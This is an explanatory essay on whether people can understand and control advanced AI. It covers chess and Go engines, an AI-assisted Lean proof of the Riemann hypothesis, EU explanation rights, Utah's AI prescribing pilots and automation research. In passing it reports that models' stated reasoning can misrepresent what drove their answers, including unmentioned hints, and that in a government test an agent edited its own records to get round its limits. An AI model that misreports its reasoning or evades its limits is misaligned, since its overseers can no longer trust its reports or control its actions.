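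AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for lines of play that the program preferred with the lists for lines it rejected, and searched for patterns that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, then dropped those that also showed up in human play and those they could not teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it examples.

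Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying the moves AlphaZero would have made, they did better on new positions based on the same concepts.

Four people is a very small sample, and without a control group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The researchers also selected concepts for being teachable, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But it is evidence that people can learn something from such a system.

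The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters learned them from examples rather than explanations. They may have learned to find better moves without being able to say why the moves were better. That hardly matters for a chess player, but a bank regulator who could recognise a dangerous trade without being able to explain why it was dangerous would have trouble justifying a decision in court.

There is also evidence that stronger play can go with less human ways of representing a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strength.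 For a yes-or-no question, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Even if a network does not use our concepts, however, we might still be able to learn some of its own.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to judge each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each real move.

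The quality of professional Go players' moves had stayed roughly level for 66 years, Scientific American reported, but it began to rise after AlphaGo beat human champions in 2016 and 2017. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Such moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but Shin and colleagues found that novelty was associated with better decisions afterwards.

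These are historical records, not an experiment, so something else might have contributed to the change. But the rise followed 66 level years and started just when superhuman programs appeared, so it is hard to explain without them. It is less clear how much the players understood. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing the reasons for them, and will then not know how to respond when an opponent plays something unexpected. Go programs typically show how likely each move is to win but not why, so players have to work out the reasons themselves.

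Games, like the wheel in Derex's experiment, give quick and clear feedback, and banking does not. The rules of games also never change, and professionals can spend all day studying positions.

### Seventeen million lines

The clearest recent case of an AI result that people could trust but not understand comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Alpöge guided the early work but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

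The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

At *s* = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same total, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore contains information about how the primes are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have two coordinates, like points on a map. He proposed that, apart from a set that mathematicians understand well, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single vertical line, at ½. If he was right, the usual estimates of how many primes there are below a given number can never be far wrong. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for instance,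 and one such estimate is about 130 too high.

AI can already help explain the Riemann Hypothesis to the public. For *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) used an AI model to produce an interactive guide that starts with a sum readers could do by hand. The claimed proof is much harder to explain. Alpöge released it only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

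### How mathematicians know that the proof is correct

A Lean proof starts from a few axioms, and each step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A program called a kernel checks the steps one at a time without relying on the proof's overall strategy, so it can check a proof that nobody understands.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

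The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

People still had to understand the statement that was proved. A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the conclusion means what a reader thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is only a few lines long, so mathematicians could be sure of the result by understanding those lines and trusting several independent programs with the other 17 million.

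Hardwig's account of expertise requires that a chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. For a computer-checked proof, the chain ends with a check that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. This is better than accepting an AI's result unchecked, and in some ways better than trusting a tired human referee. But the check works because mathematicians could say exactly what they wanted proved. Nobody has defined a fair loan or a reasonable prison sentence precisely enough for a computer to check one in the same way.

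### Why is the theorem true?

McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Buzzard had set out the four checks a week before the announcement, so he was not doubting the result.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had described this situation in September, after OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, whose steps a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp, share and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

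They conclude that AI has answered such questions without really solving them. De Toffoli and Duede apply much the same distinction to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The distinction is sound, though the dispute is partly about the word "solve", and "empty" seems too strong, since mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis and can now drop that assumption. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, makes a similar distinction. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and that the prize's principles concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

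Mathematicians have a practical reason to want the ideas as well as the answer. In early September, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that an answer to that problem would do little for weather forecasters, and that its value lay in the methods people would develop while working on it. Tao (2026) worried that an AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of such advances. If he is right, getting answers from AI could leave people understanding less than if they had kept working without it.

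### Making the proof shorter

On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it and two other new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations for fluids came first because it had a proof that people could read. A Navier–Stokes result, which had a clear general strategy but still needed a properly written proof, came second, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

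People began working on it immediately. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof in two editions. The table is based on someone reading Lean at ten seconds a line and mathematical prose at an hour a page, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

| Version | Released in November 2026 | Length | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20th | 17 million lines | Almost 24 years |
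| Rubinstein's written guide, second draft | 22nd | 265 pages | 33 working days |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25th | 300,000 lines | 104 working days |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25th | 76,000 lines | 26 working days |

A person can read every line of a proof without understanding it, and the shortest proof isn't necessarily the clearest. Sernau's readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. A version for people might eventually be shorter than either, since formal proofs are usually longer than human ones. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its human version the de Bruijn factor.

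The general outline of the argument was clear within days. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, certain sums over the prime numbers would have to grow beyond a certain size. The proof shows that these sums stay below that size over suitable ranges, so there can be no such zero. Any relevant zeros off the line would come in mirror-image pairs, so there can be none to the left either, and all the relevant zeros must lie on the line.

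Most of the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling, which requires a great deal of modern number theory. Rubinstein's guide reduces this part to thirteen hypotheses stated in traditional terms, and does not yet prove any of them in full. So in early December mathematicians understood the end of the argument fairly well, but not how to establish the ceiling it depends on. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

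This looks much more like a shortage of time than like cognitive closure. Within a week, people had a proof more than 200 times shorter and a rough map of the argument. Some part of the proof may still have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, but nothing so far suggests that people lack the concepts to understand it.

They did need AI to get this far. Claude helped to shorten the proof, and Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude and two other AI systems. Relying on AI like this is fairly safe in mathematics, because a computer can check any step that someone doubts. AI can also catch human mistakes. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, but about eight hours after it went online, Vakil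 added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

But mathematics is close to the best case. The proof is public and will never change, and many of the best mathematicians want to understand it. An AI system that trades bonds may be secret, and its owner may replace it next month. Few people would spend years working out why it made a trade that is already over.

Harari is therefore probably wrong that AI-run finance must be beyond the human brain, at least in the sense that money is beyond a horse. But his forecast that nobody will understand it could still come true if AI systems produce new strategies faster than people can digest the old ones. Unlike horses, people could understand any strategy they chose to study, but the number of strategies they hadn't studied would keep growing.

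### When the explanation is wrong

People without time to study a system will want a short explanation of it, probably from an AI. Every short explanation leaves out details. This does no harm if those details would not change the answer to the reader's question, which is the test Brunnermeier uses to define understanding. But a layperson may be unable to tell whether a missing detail matters.

Suppose a bank explains its lending model with a simple rule about income and debt, and the rule matches the model's decisions 95 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 applications, the rule gives a different answer from the model for 500. These applicants are likely to include people with unusual circumstances, such as self-employed people with irregular earnings, who may most need an explanation. The bank could truthfully call its rule 95 per cent accurate and still mislead nearly all of these applicants.

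An explanation can also fail to match what it claims to explain. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a written proof and a computer-checked proof in Lean. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two and found that they did not correspond. Someone who read the written proof, believing that a computer had checked it, would have been studying a different argument from the one in the Lean proof.

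AI systems can be similarly unreliable when they describe their own reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the approximate total, while another worked out that it had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing, and had learned a different way of doing it during training.

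Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people more to inspect. Other Anthropic researchers tested how reliable this reasoning is in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer because of a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiments show that a fluent explanation can't be assumed to be a record of what happened.

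People are unreliable about their own reasons too. In a study from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when they explained their choice. A loan officer's honest explanation may therefore be no better than a model's. Still, a loan officer's colleagues know roughly how people think and can guess when an explanation is an excuse, whereas they have much less experience of judging a machine's explanations.

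Researchers took two main approaches to this problem in 2025 and 2026. Some trace what happens inside a network, as in the addition example. This can give strong evidence about a single answer, but it takes a lot of work and often fails. The Anthropic team said in 2025 that its method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Other researchers test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its behaviour. This reasoning has helped them spot some kinds of misconduct, but they worry that training could teach models to write reassuring text while the misconduct continues. As of late 2026, neither approach can reliably produce a complete and accurate account of a complex decision.

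People can still test an explanation of a decision by changing the facts involved and checking whether the decision changes. If a bank blames a refusal on the applicant's debts, but its model also refuses the same application without them, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Such tests are easy when an explanation involves three facts that can each be true or false, because there are only eight combinations to try. With twenty such facts, there are more than a million. A computer could run all the tests in an afternoon, but people would then need a short and accurate explanation of the results.

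## Can people control a system without understanding it, and is control enough?

Harari's fifth premise is that people have no say in how a system treats them if they depend on it and nobody can explain it both briefly and accurately. A bank's lending model could be such a system. Horse riding is a counterexample to the premise. People rode horses for thousands of years before anyone knew about brain cells, and the horses mostly went where their riders wanted.

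### What the rider can do and the horse cannot

Understanding a system can mean knowing how it works or being able to predict what it will do. Control also involves checking whether its results are good and setting its goals. People often have some of these four abilities without the others.

| | Knows how it works | Can predict it | Can check its results | Can set its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
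| A rider with a horse | Barely | Usually | Yes, at once | Mostly |
| A meteorologist with a hurricane | Yes | For a few days | Yes | No |
| A club player with a chess program | Barely | Not its moves, but it will win | Yes | Yes |
| A horse with its owner | No | Mealtimes, for example | Only whether it is fed and comfortable | No |

People can control a system without being able to predict what it will do. A club chess player can't predict a chess program's moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can decide which games it plays and when to switch it off. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee control over it. A meteorologist understands a hurricane but can't do anything about it.

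A horse can tell whether its owner has fed it, but it cannot change the owner's plans. It would probably be just as powerless if it understood money. Roman slaves understood money, and their owners could still sell them. So horses are a poor example of creatures that are powerless because they do not understand.

However, riders have advantages that people may lack with AI. Horses change little from one generation to the next, so a rider can rely on long experience, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. Riders also understand horses much better than horses understand them, but an AI agent could understand people better than they understand it, which Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding.

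A closer comparison might be with people who control others more expert than themselves. Shareholders dismiss chief executives and governments dismiss generals, though they usually couldn't do those jobs themselves. They can consult other executives and generals, and the person they dismiss normally leaves. If a general refuses to leave, the government's lack of military expertise matters less than its inability to enforce the dismissal.

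### The prime minister and the algorithm

In an older example of Harari's, an algorithm warns a prime minister that a huge financial crisis is about to happen and tells her what to do. It can't explain why, because "your brain just can't analyze all the data". Harari concludes that the prime minister is still officially in charge, but the algorithm is "running the show".

She could make a sensible decision without knowing why the algorithm issued a warning if she knew how reliable its warnings were. Suppose a crisis begins about once in 20 years, or 240 months, and the algorithm predicts 90 per cent of crises but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other months. Over 240 months, it would produce on average 0.9 correct warnings and about 2.4 false ones, so each warning would have about a 27 per cent chance of being correct.

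Although the warning is probably false, she may still have good reason to act. If a crisis would cost £200 billion, and the proposed measures would halve the chance of it, they are worth about 0.27 × 0.5 × £200 billion, or £27 billion. She should take them if they cost £10 billion, but not if they cost £50 billion. She makes this decision herself, using the algorithm's forecast.

But crises are so rare that she has no good way to learn those figures. She may not learn much afterwards either. If she acts and no crisis follows, she can't tell whether the measures worked or the warning was false.

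The prime minister also has a political reason to obey. If she ignores the warning and the banks fail, everyone will blame her, but if she acts needlessly, she can say that she prevented a disaster. A prime minister who expects this will approve almost anything the algorithm proposes, and then Harari is right that the algorithm is in control.

Politicians have faced something similar without AI. In September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets, and asked it to act within days. Few members could have valued those assets, but they questioned the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and heard from economists who opposed the plan. The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill by 228 votes to 205, then passed another version on 3 October. The final law released the money in stages and created bodies to oversee it.

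Congress therefore influenced a decision that most of its members could not fully assess. It had about two weeks and access to experts who disagreed with each other, whereas Harari's prime minister might have neither the time nor such experts.

### How to check a system without looking inside it

She could begin with the algorithm's track record. Suppose it correctly predicted the country's last three crises. Even an algorithm that catches only 37 per cent of crises would do this about one time in twenty. And if the developers have updated the algorithm since, the record belongs to an earlier version.

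Long records can also mislead if the worst failures are rare. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if a system hasn't failed in *n* independent attempts, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For a system that has made 600 independent decisions without a serious mistake, that rate could be as high as one in 200.

The prime minister could ask another AI system for a second opinion. If each system is wrong in one case in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. But suppose half of each system's mistakes come from a shared cause, such as an error in the official statistics. Both will then be wrong in about one case in 200, 50 times as often.

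Computer scientists have known for decades that people working independently can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program, then ran a million tests on them. Different versions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Language models have a similar problem. In one set of tests reported by Elliot Kim and colleagues in 2025, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match about 33 per cent of the time.

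A government with more time can run a reversible trial. It might let an algorithm decide a few hundred benefit claims, for example, and then pay anyone the algorithm wrongly refused. This works less well when a system behaves differently at a larger scale. A program that sells £1 million of bonds barely affects their price, but one that sells £10 billion may cause the fall it was designed to avoid. Some decisions also cannot be reversed, such as a prison sentence that someone has already served.

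Trials and track records both depend on measuring the right thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, which its designers used as a measure of need. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

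The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still been unfair. The researchers discovered the problem by comparing its scores with patients' actual illnesses, and they didn't need to explain each score to do so. People can check an opaque system quite well if they know what they want from it and have an independent way to measure whether they are getting it.

### Utah loosens its checks on AI prescribing

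The US state of Utah is using this approach in medicine. It can suspend some of its rules while a company tests a new technology. In January 2026 it began letting an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the checks are supposed to loosen. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

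On 5 October another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage of 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and physicians review its decisions daily. After that stage, physicians review only a weekly sample.

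Physicians only have to judge whether the treatment is suitable, which doesn't require knowing how Nolla's AI interprets a photograph of someone's face. The AI also chooses from a fixed list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and does not handle severe acne. If it chooses badly, the patient will usually notice within weeks and can try something else.

Doctronic's medicines for blood pressure and diabetes are harder to check by results, because a wrong dose may do harm slowly. The company says its AI agrees with human physicians 97 per cent of the time and has caused no adverse events. Nolla gives a figure of more than 96 per cent. The State of Utah reports in slides that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. That rate is a better standard than perfect agreement.

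But a physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong if neither has seen the patient's latest blood test. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who warned in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The researchers found nothing in the public documents showing that Doctronic's AI had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

The numbers are also small. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 cases that reviewers flagged for safety concerns, both physicians disagreed with the AI. Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 200, by the rule of thumb for systems that have not yet failed. At that rate, a million renewals a year would lead to 5,000 cases of serious harm.

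Checking results gives people control only if someone can act on what they find. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the head of Utah's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned about the Doctronic pilot from the news. In March, eleven board members asked the state to halt the pilot, but it continued. Five AI specialists, none of them a physician, were supervising it at the time.

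Utah seems to have learned something from this. It involved members of the licensing board in developing the Nolla pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required private arbitration, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's decisions. Officials could make this improvement without knowing more about how either AI works.

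### Can ordinary engineering and law keep people in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to control advanced AI mainly by such familiar means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to give AI good values and trust it to act safely. The other is to have a person approve every action, which either becomes a formality or makes a firm too slow to compete.

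They point to many methods between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before a company uses it and periodically afterwards. An automatic cut-off can stop it when some measurement passes a limit. Engineers can limit its access to the data and tools it needs, and design its actions so that people can undo them.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. It lets the agent pay only 40 known suppliers, up to £5,000 each per day, and the bank holds every payment for 24 hours. The agent can't spend more than £200,000 a day, however strange its reasoning, and staff have a day to cancel any payment that looks wrong.

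Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless companies will not necessarily win. Competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking dangerous because companies did not pay the full cost of accidents, and regulation changed that. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which took more risks and lost its licence. They concede that social media did not follow this pattern, and they leave military AI out of their argument.

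Their case relies on a prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI. They expect few tasks to be like chess, where a human can add almost nothing to a program's play. In November 2026 Claude outpaced the mathematician Levent Alpöge in the last stages of proving the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that parts of mathematics may already be becoming like chess. But people could still check the proof by computer, so they did not lose control when they were outpaced.

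The forecasting group AI Futures Project disagrees with most of this. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years of 2025 and soon overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It also disputes that external controls are enough if an AI's goals are wrong. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

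Narayanan and Kapoor observed that hospitals and courts adopt complicated models slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences. AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted, another objection that doesn't depend on what future AI can do. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital committee's approval. A hospital can't easily install an automatic cut-off in a conversation on a doctor's own phone.

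Those doctors still sign the prescriptions, so their use of ChatGPT does not show that people have lost control. But Harari's prime minister also signs the emergency measures, so the same argument would apply to him.

The methods also require someone to decide in advance what would count as going wrong. This is easy for an agent that pays bills and much harder for one that helps set interest rates. Limits on individual agents may not limit what they do together. If 10,000 companies each let an agent sell £1 million of shares a day, the agents could sell £10 billion a day between them without any of them exceeding its limit. An agent might also work around its limits, as in the British government's test where one edited its own records.

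Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case about single systems with well-defined jobs, the kind of AI that firms mostly use now. Their methods would do less to control a whole institution of interacting agents, which might also need measures such as Brunnermeier's separate markets.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

European Union law also gives some control to the person affected by a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually demand that a human review it. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

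Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses that word only in its non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that they could not afford it.

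The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation they could understand of how the firm had actually used their data to reach the result. The firm might satisfy this by telling them how much different personal data would have changed the result, but not by just sending them a complicated formula. If a firm says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer can see.

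Such an explanation can be useful without revealing how the whole model works. A customer who learns that earning €200 more a month would have changed the decision can check whether the firm recorded their income correctly. They can also challenge the firm if it rejects a later application with the higher income. The right therefore mainly helps people predict a system and check its results.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will let people seriously harmed by a decision ask what role AI played in it and what its main elements were. This right covers certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice.

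The EU first set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In June 2026 it postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that check individuals' credit, to 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* for systems listed in Annex III of the act, the list that Article 86 refers to. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But people may find it hard to use before the definition of a high-risk system takes effect.

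These rights help individuals with decisions about themselves, but they would not help much with Harari's main example, because financial markets affect people without making a decision about any one of them. Suppose AI-run bond trading pushes up interest rates, and the couple with the £250,000 mortgage have to pay £150 more a month when their fixed rate ends. They could ask their bank why it offered them that rate, but the bank would say that rates had risen, and nobody would have to explain the bond market to them.

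### What if the system treats people well?

Suppose an AI-run government makes people richer and healthier than any human government has, but those people cannot follow its reasons or change its goals. They would be much like the well-kept humans in Butler's letter. Several philosophers think they would still have reason to complain.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He starts from David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund argues that even if some people know better than others what a government should do, this does not give them the right to rule. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher argues that opaque algorithms raise the same problem, because people must obey decisions whose reasons they cannot assess.

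Danaher doubts there is an easy solution. People could refuse to use such algorithms, but they would lose the benefits, and many would be unwilling to refuse. They could try to keep up by working with AI or by using it to watch the powerful in return, but this might leave them just as dependent on systems they could not understand.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar distinguishes between what power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. Good results can justify only the first. He also thinks that the powerful owe explanations to the whole community, not only to individuals who have lost out, because citizens have to judge together whether the power is legitimate.

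This would fill part of the gap in EU law. A government could tell the public who chose an AI system's goals, what tests it had passed and who could overrule it, even if nobody could explain every decision. But if the system treated two towns differently and no one could say why, citizens could not judge whether it had used its power properly.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will. He thinks a slave with a kind master, for example, is unfree even if the master never interferes. The slave still has to hope that the master stays kind, and may flatter him to make sure.

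People under a generous AI government might be in the same position, but it is not obvious who their master would be. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate people, so a flood can ruin a farmer without making him unfree in this sense. If a company could change the AI's goals whenever it liked, everyone would be at that company's mercy. If nobody could change them, Pettit's argument would apply only if the AI itself counted as an agent. In either case, citizens could protect themselves if they could effectively challenge the system and change its goals.

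Other philosophers judge institutions by their results. Richard Arneson has argued that people have no basic right to a share of political power, and that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. In a hypothetical hospital with too few beds, 900 of every 1,000 patients survive if a rule everyone understands assigns the beds, and 930 survive if an AI system no one understands does. Anyone who prefers the rule has to justify the 30 additional deaths. Alex John London similarly argued in 2019 that doctors often have good reason to prefer a treatment that demonstrably works to one they can explain.

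Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have also criticised Pettit's account of freedom, arguing that it matters how likely others are to interfere, not just whether they could. If they are right, a master who will almost certainly never interfere is a much smaller threat to freedom than Pettit believes.

The hospital example is convincing because almost everyone agrees that survival is good, and anyone can count the survivors. People disagree more about how much economic growth to give up for more equality, or how many guilty people a court should acquit to avoid convicting one innocent person. An AI could be very good at achieving such goals, but someone has to choose them before anyone can judge its results.

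Even a person who cares only about results has a reason to want control, because a system that works well now may not always do so. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it starts to do serious harm. The chance that this happens within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The harm might last a year or two if people can correct the system, but it could continue indefinitely if they can't.

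Pettit and Arneson disagree most about a system that is certain to stay good. Pettit would say people under it are still unfree, while Arneson would say they have lost nothing important. If a system might fail, both have reason to want people to be able to change its goals or stop it. But people can use that power only if they can manage without the system while they repair or replace it.

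## Could people stop relying on such systems?

A government may have the legal power to stop an AI system but be unable to use that power because nobody else can do the system's work. Harari's fourth premise is that people will come to depend in this way on institutions they don't understand.

People can rely on a system that they could still do without. A driver who follows a satnav to work every morning could probably get there without it, but one who has never learned to read a map may be stuck in a strange city if it fails. The premise therefore needs an account of how a convenience becomes a necessity.

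### What automation did to factory operators

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where computers ran normal operations. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the process and take over if it went wrong.

Taking over from an automated system is hard. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a beginner. The veteran will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Finding out what the plant has been doing takes time too. Operators who ran plants by hand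 sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

Watching an automated system is no easier, because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

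Companies usually install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A loan officer is in the same position if she has to approve the decisions of a model that predicts defaults better than she does.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have this experience.

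Much of this was reasoning from a small number of studies, and automation has not always turned out badly. Airlines have automated much more of flying since 1983, and flying has become far safer. But pilots also practise regularly in simulators, one of the remedies Bainbridge proposed. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice in their normal work.

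### How a bank could lose its fallback

Suppose a bank employs 100 credit analysts and starts using an AI model to decide on loans. In the first year, the bank relies on the model but could still manage without it, because the analysts could take over the next day if it failed.

The analysts now spend their days approving the model's decisions, so they get less practice at making their own. Each year 8 per cent of them leave and the bank doesn't replace them. It has 43 analysts after ten years and 19 after twenty. At some point it also stops collecting the documents that analysts used to read, because the model doesn't need them. By then the bank could return to human decisions only by hiring and training a new department, and it would have few people left to do the training.

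This can happen even if everyone at the bank makes sensible decisions. Suppose the 40 remaining analysts cost £3 million a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure in which they would save the bank £200 million. They are worth £2 million a year to the bank on average, so it saves money by letting them go. But if they would also save customers and other firms £300 million in such a failure, their total value averages £5 million a year. The bank has no reason to count the benefit to others unless a regulator requires it to. A competitor that has already closed its own department can also offer cheaper loans.

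People sometimes rebuild a fallback after abandoning it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellites made this seem unnecessary, then brought back a short course in 2015, partly because of fears about cyberattacks. This was fairly easy because the method still worked and the textbooks still existed. A bank that wanted its analysts back would find this harder if borrowers, products and competitors had all changed while it relied on the model.

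### Do doctors lose their skill when they use AI?

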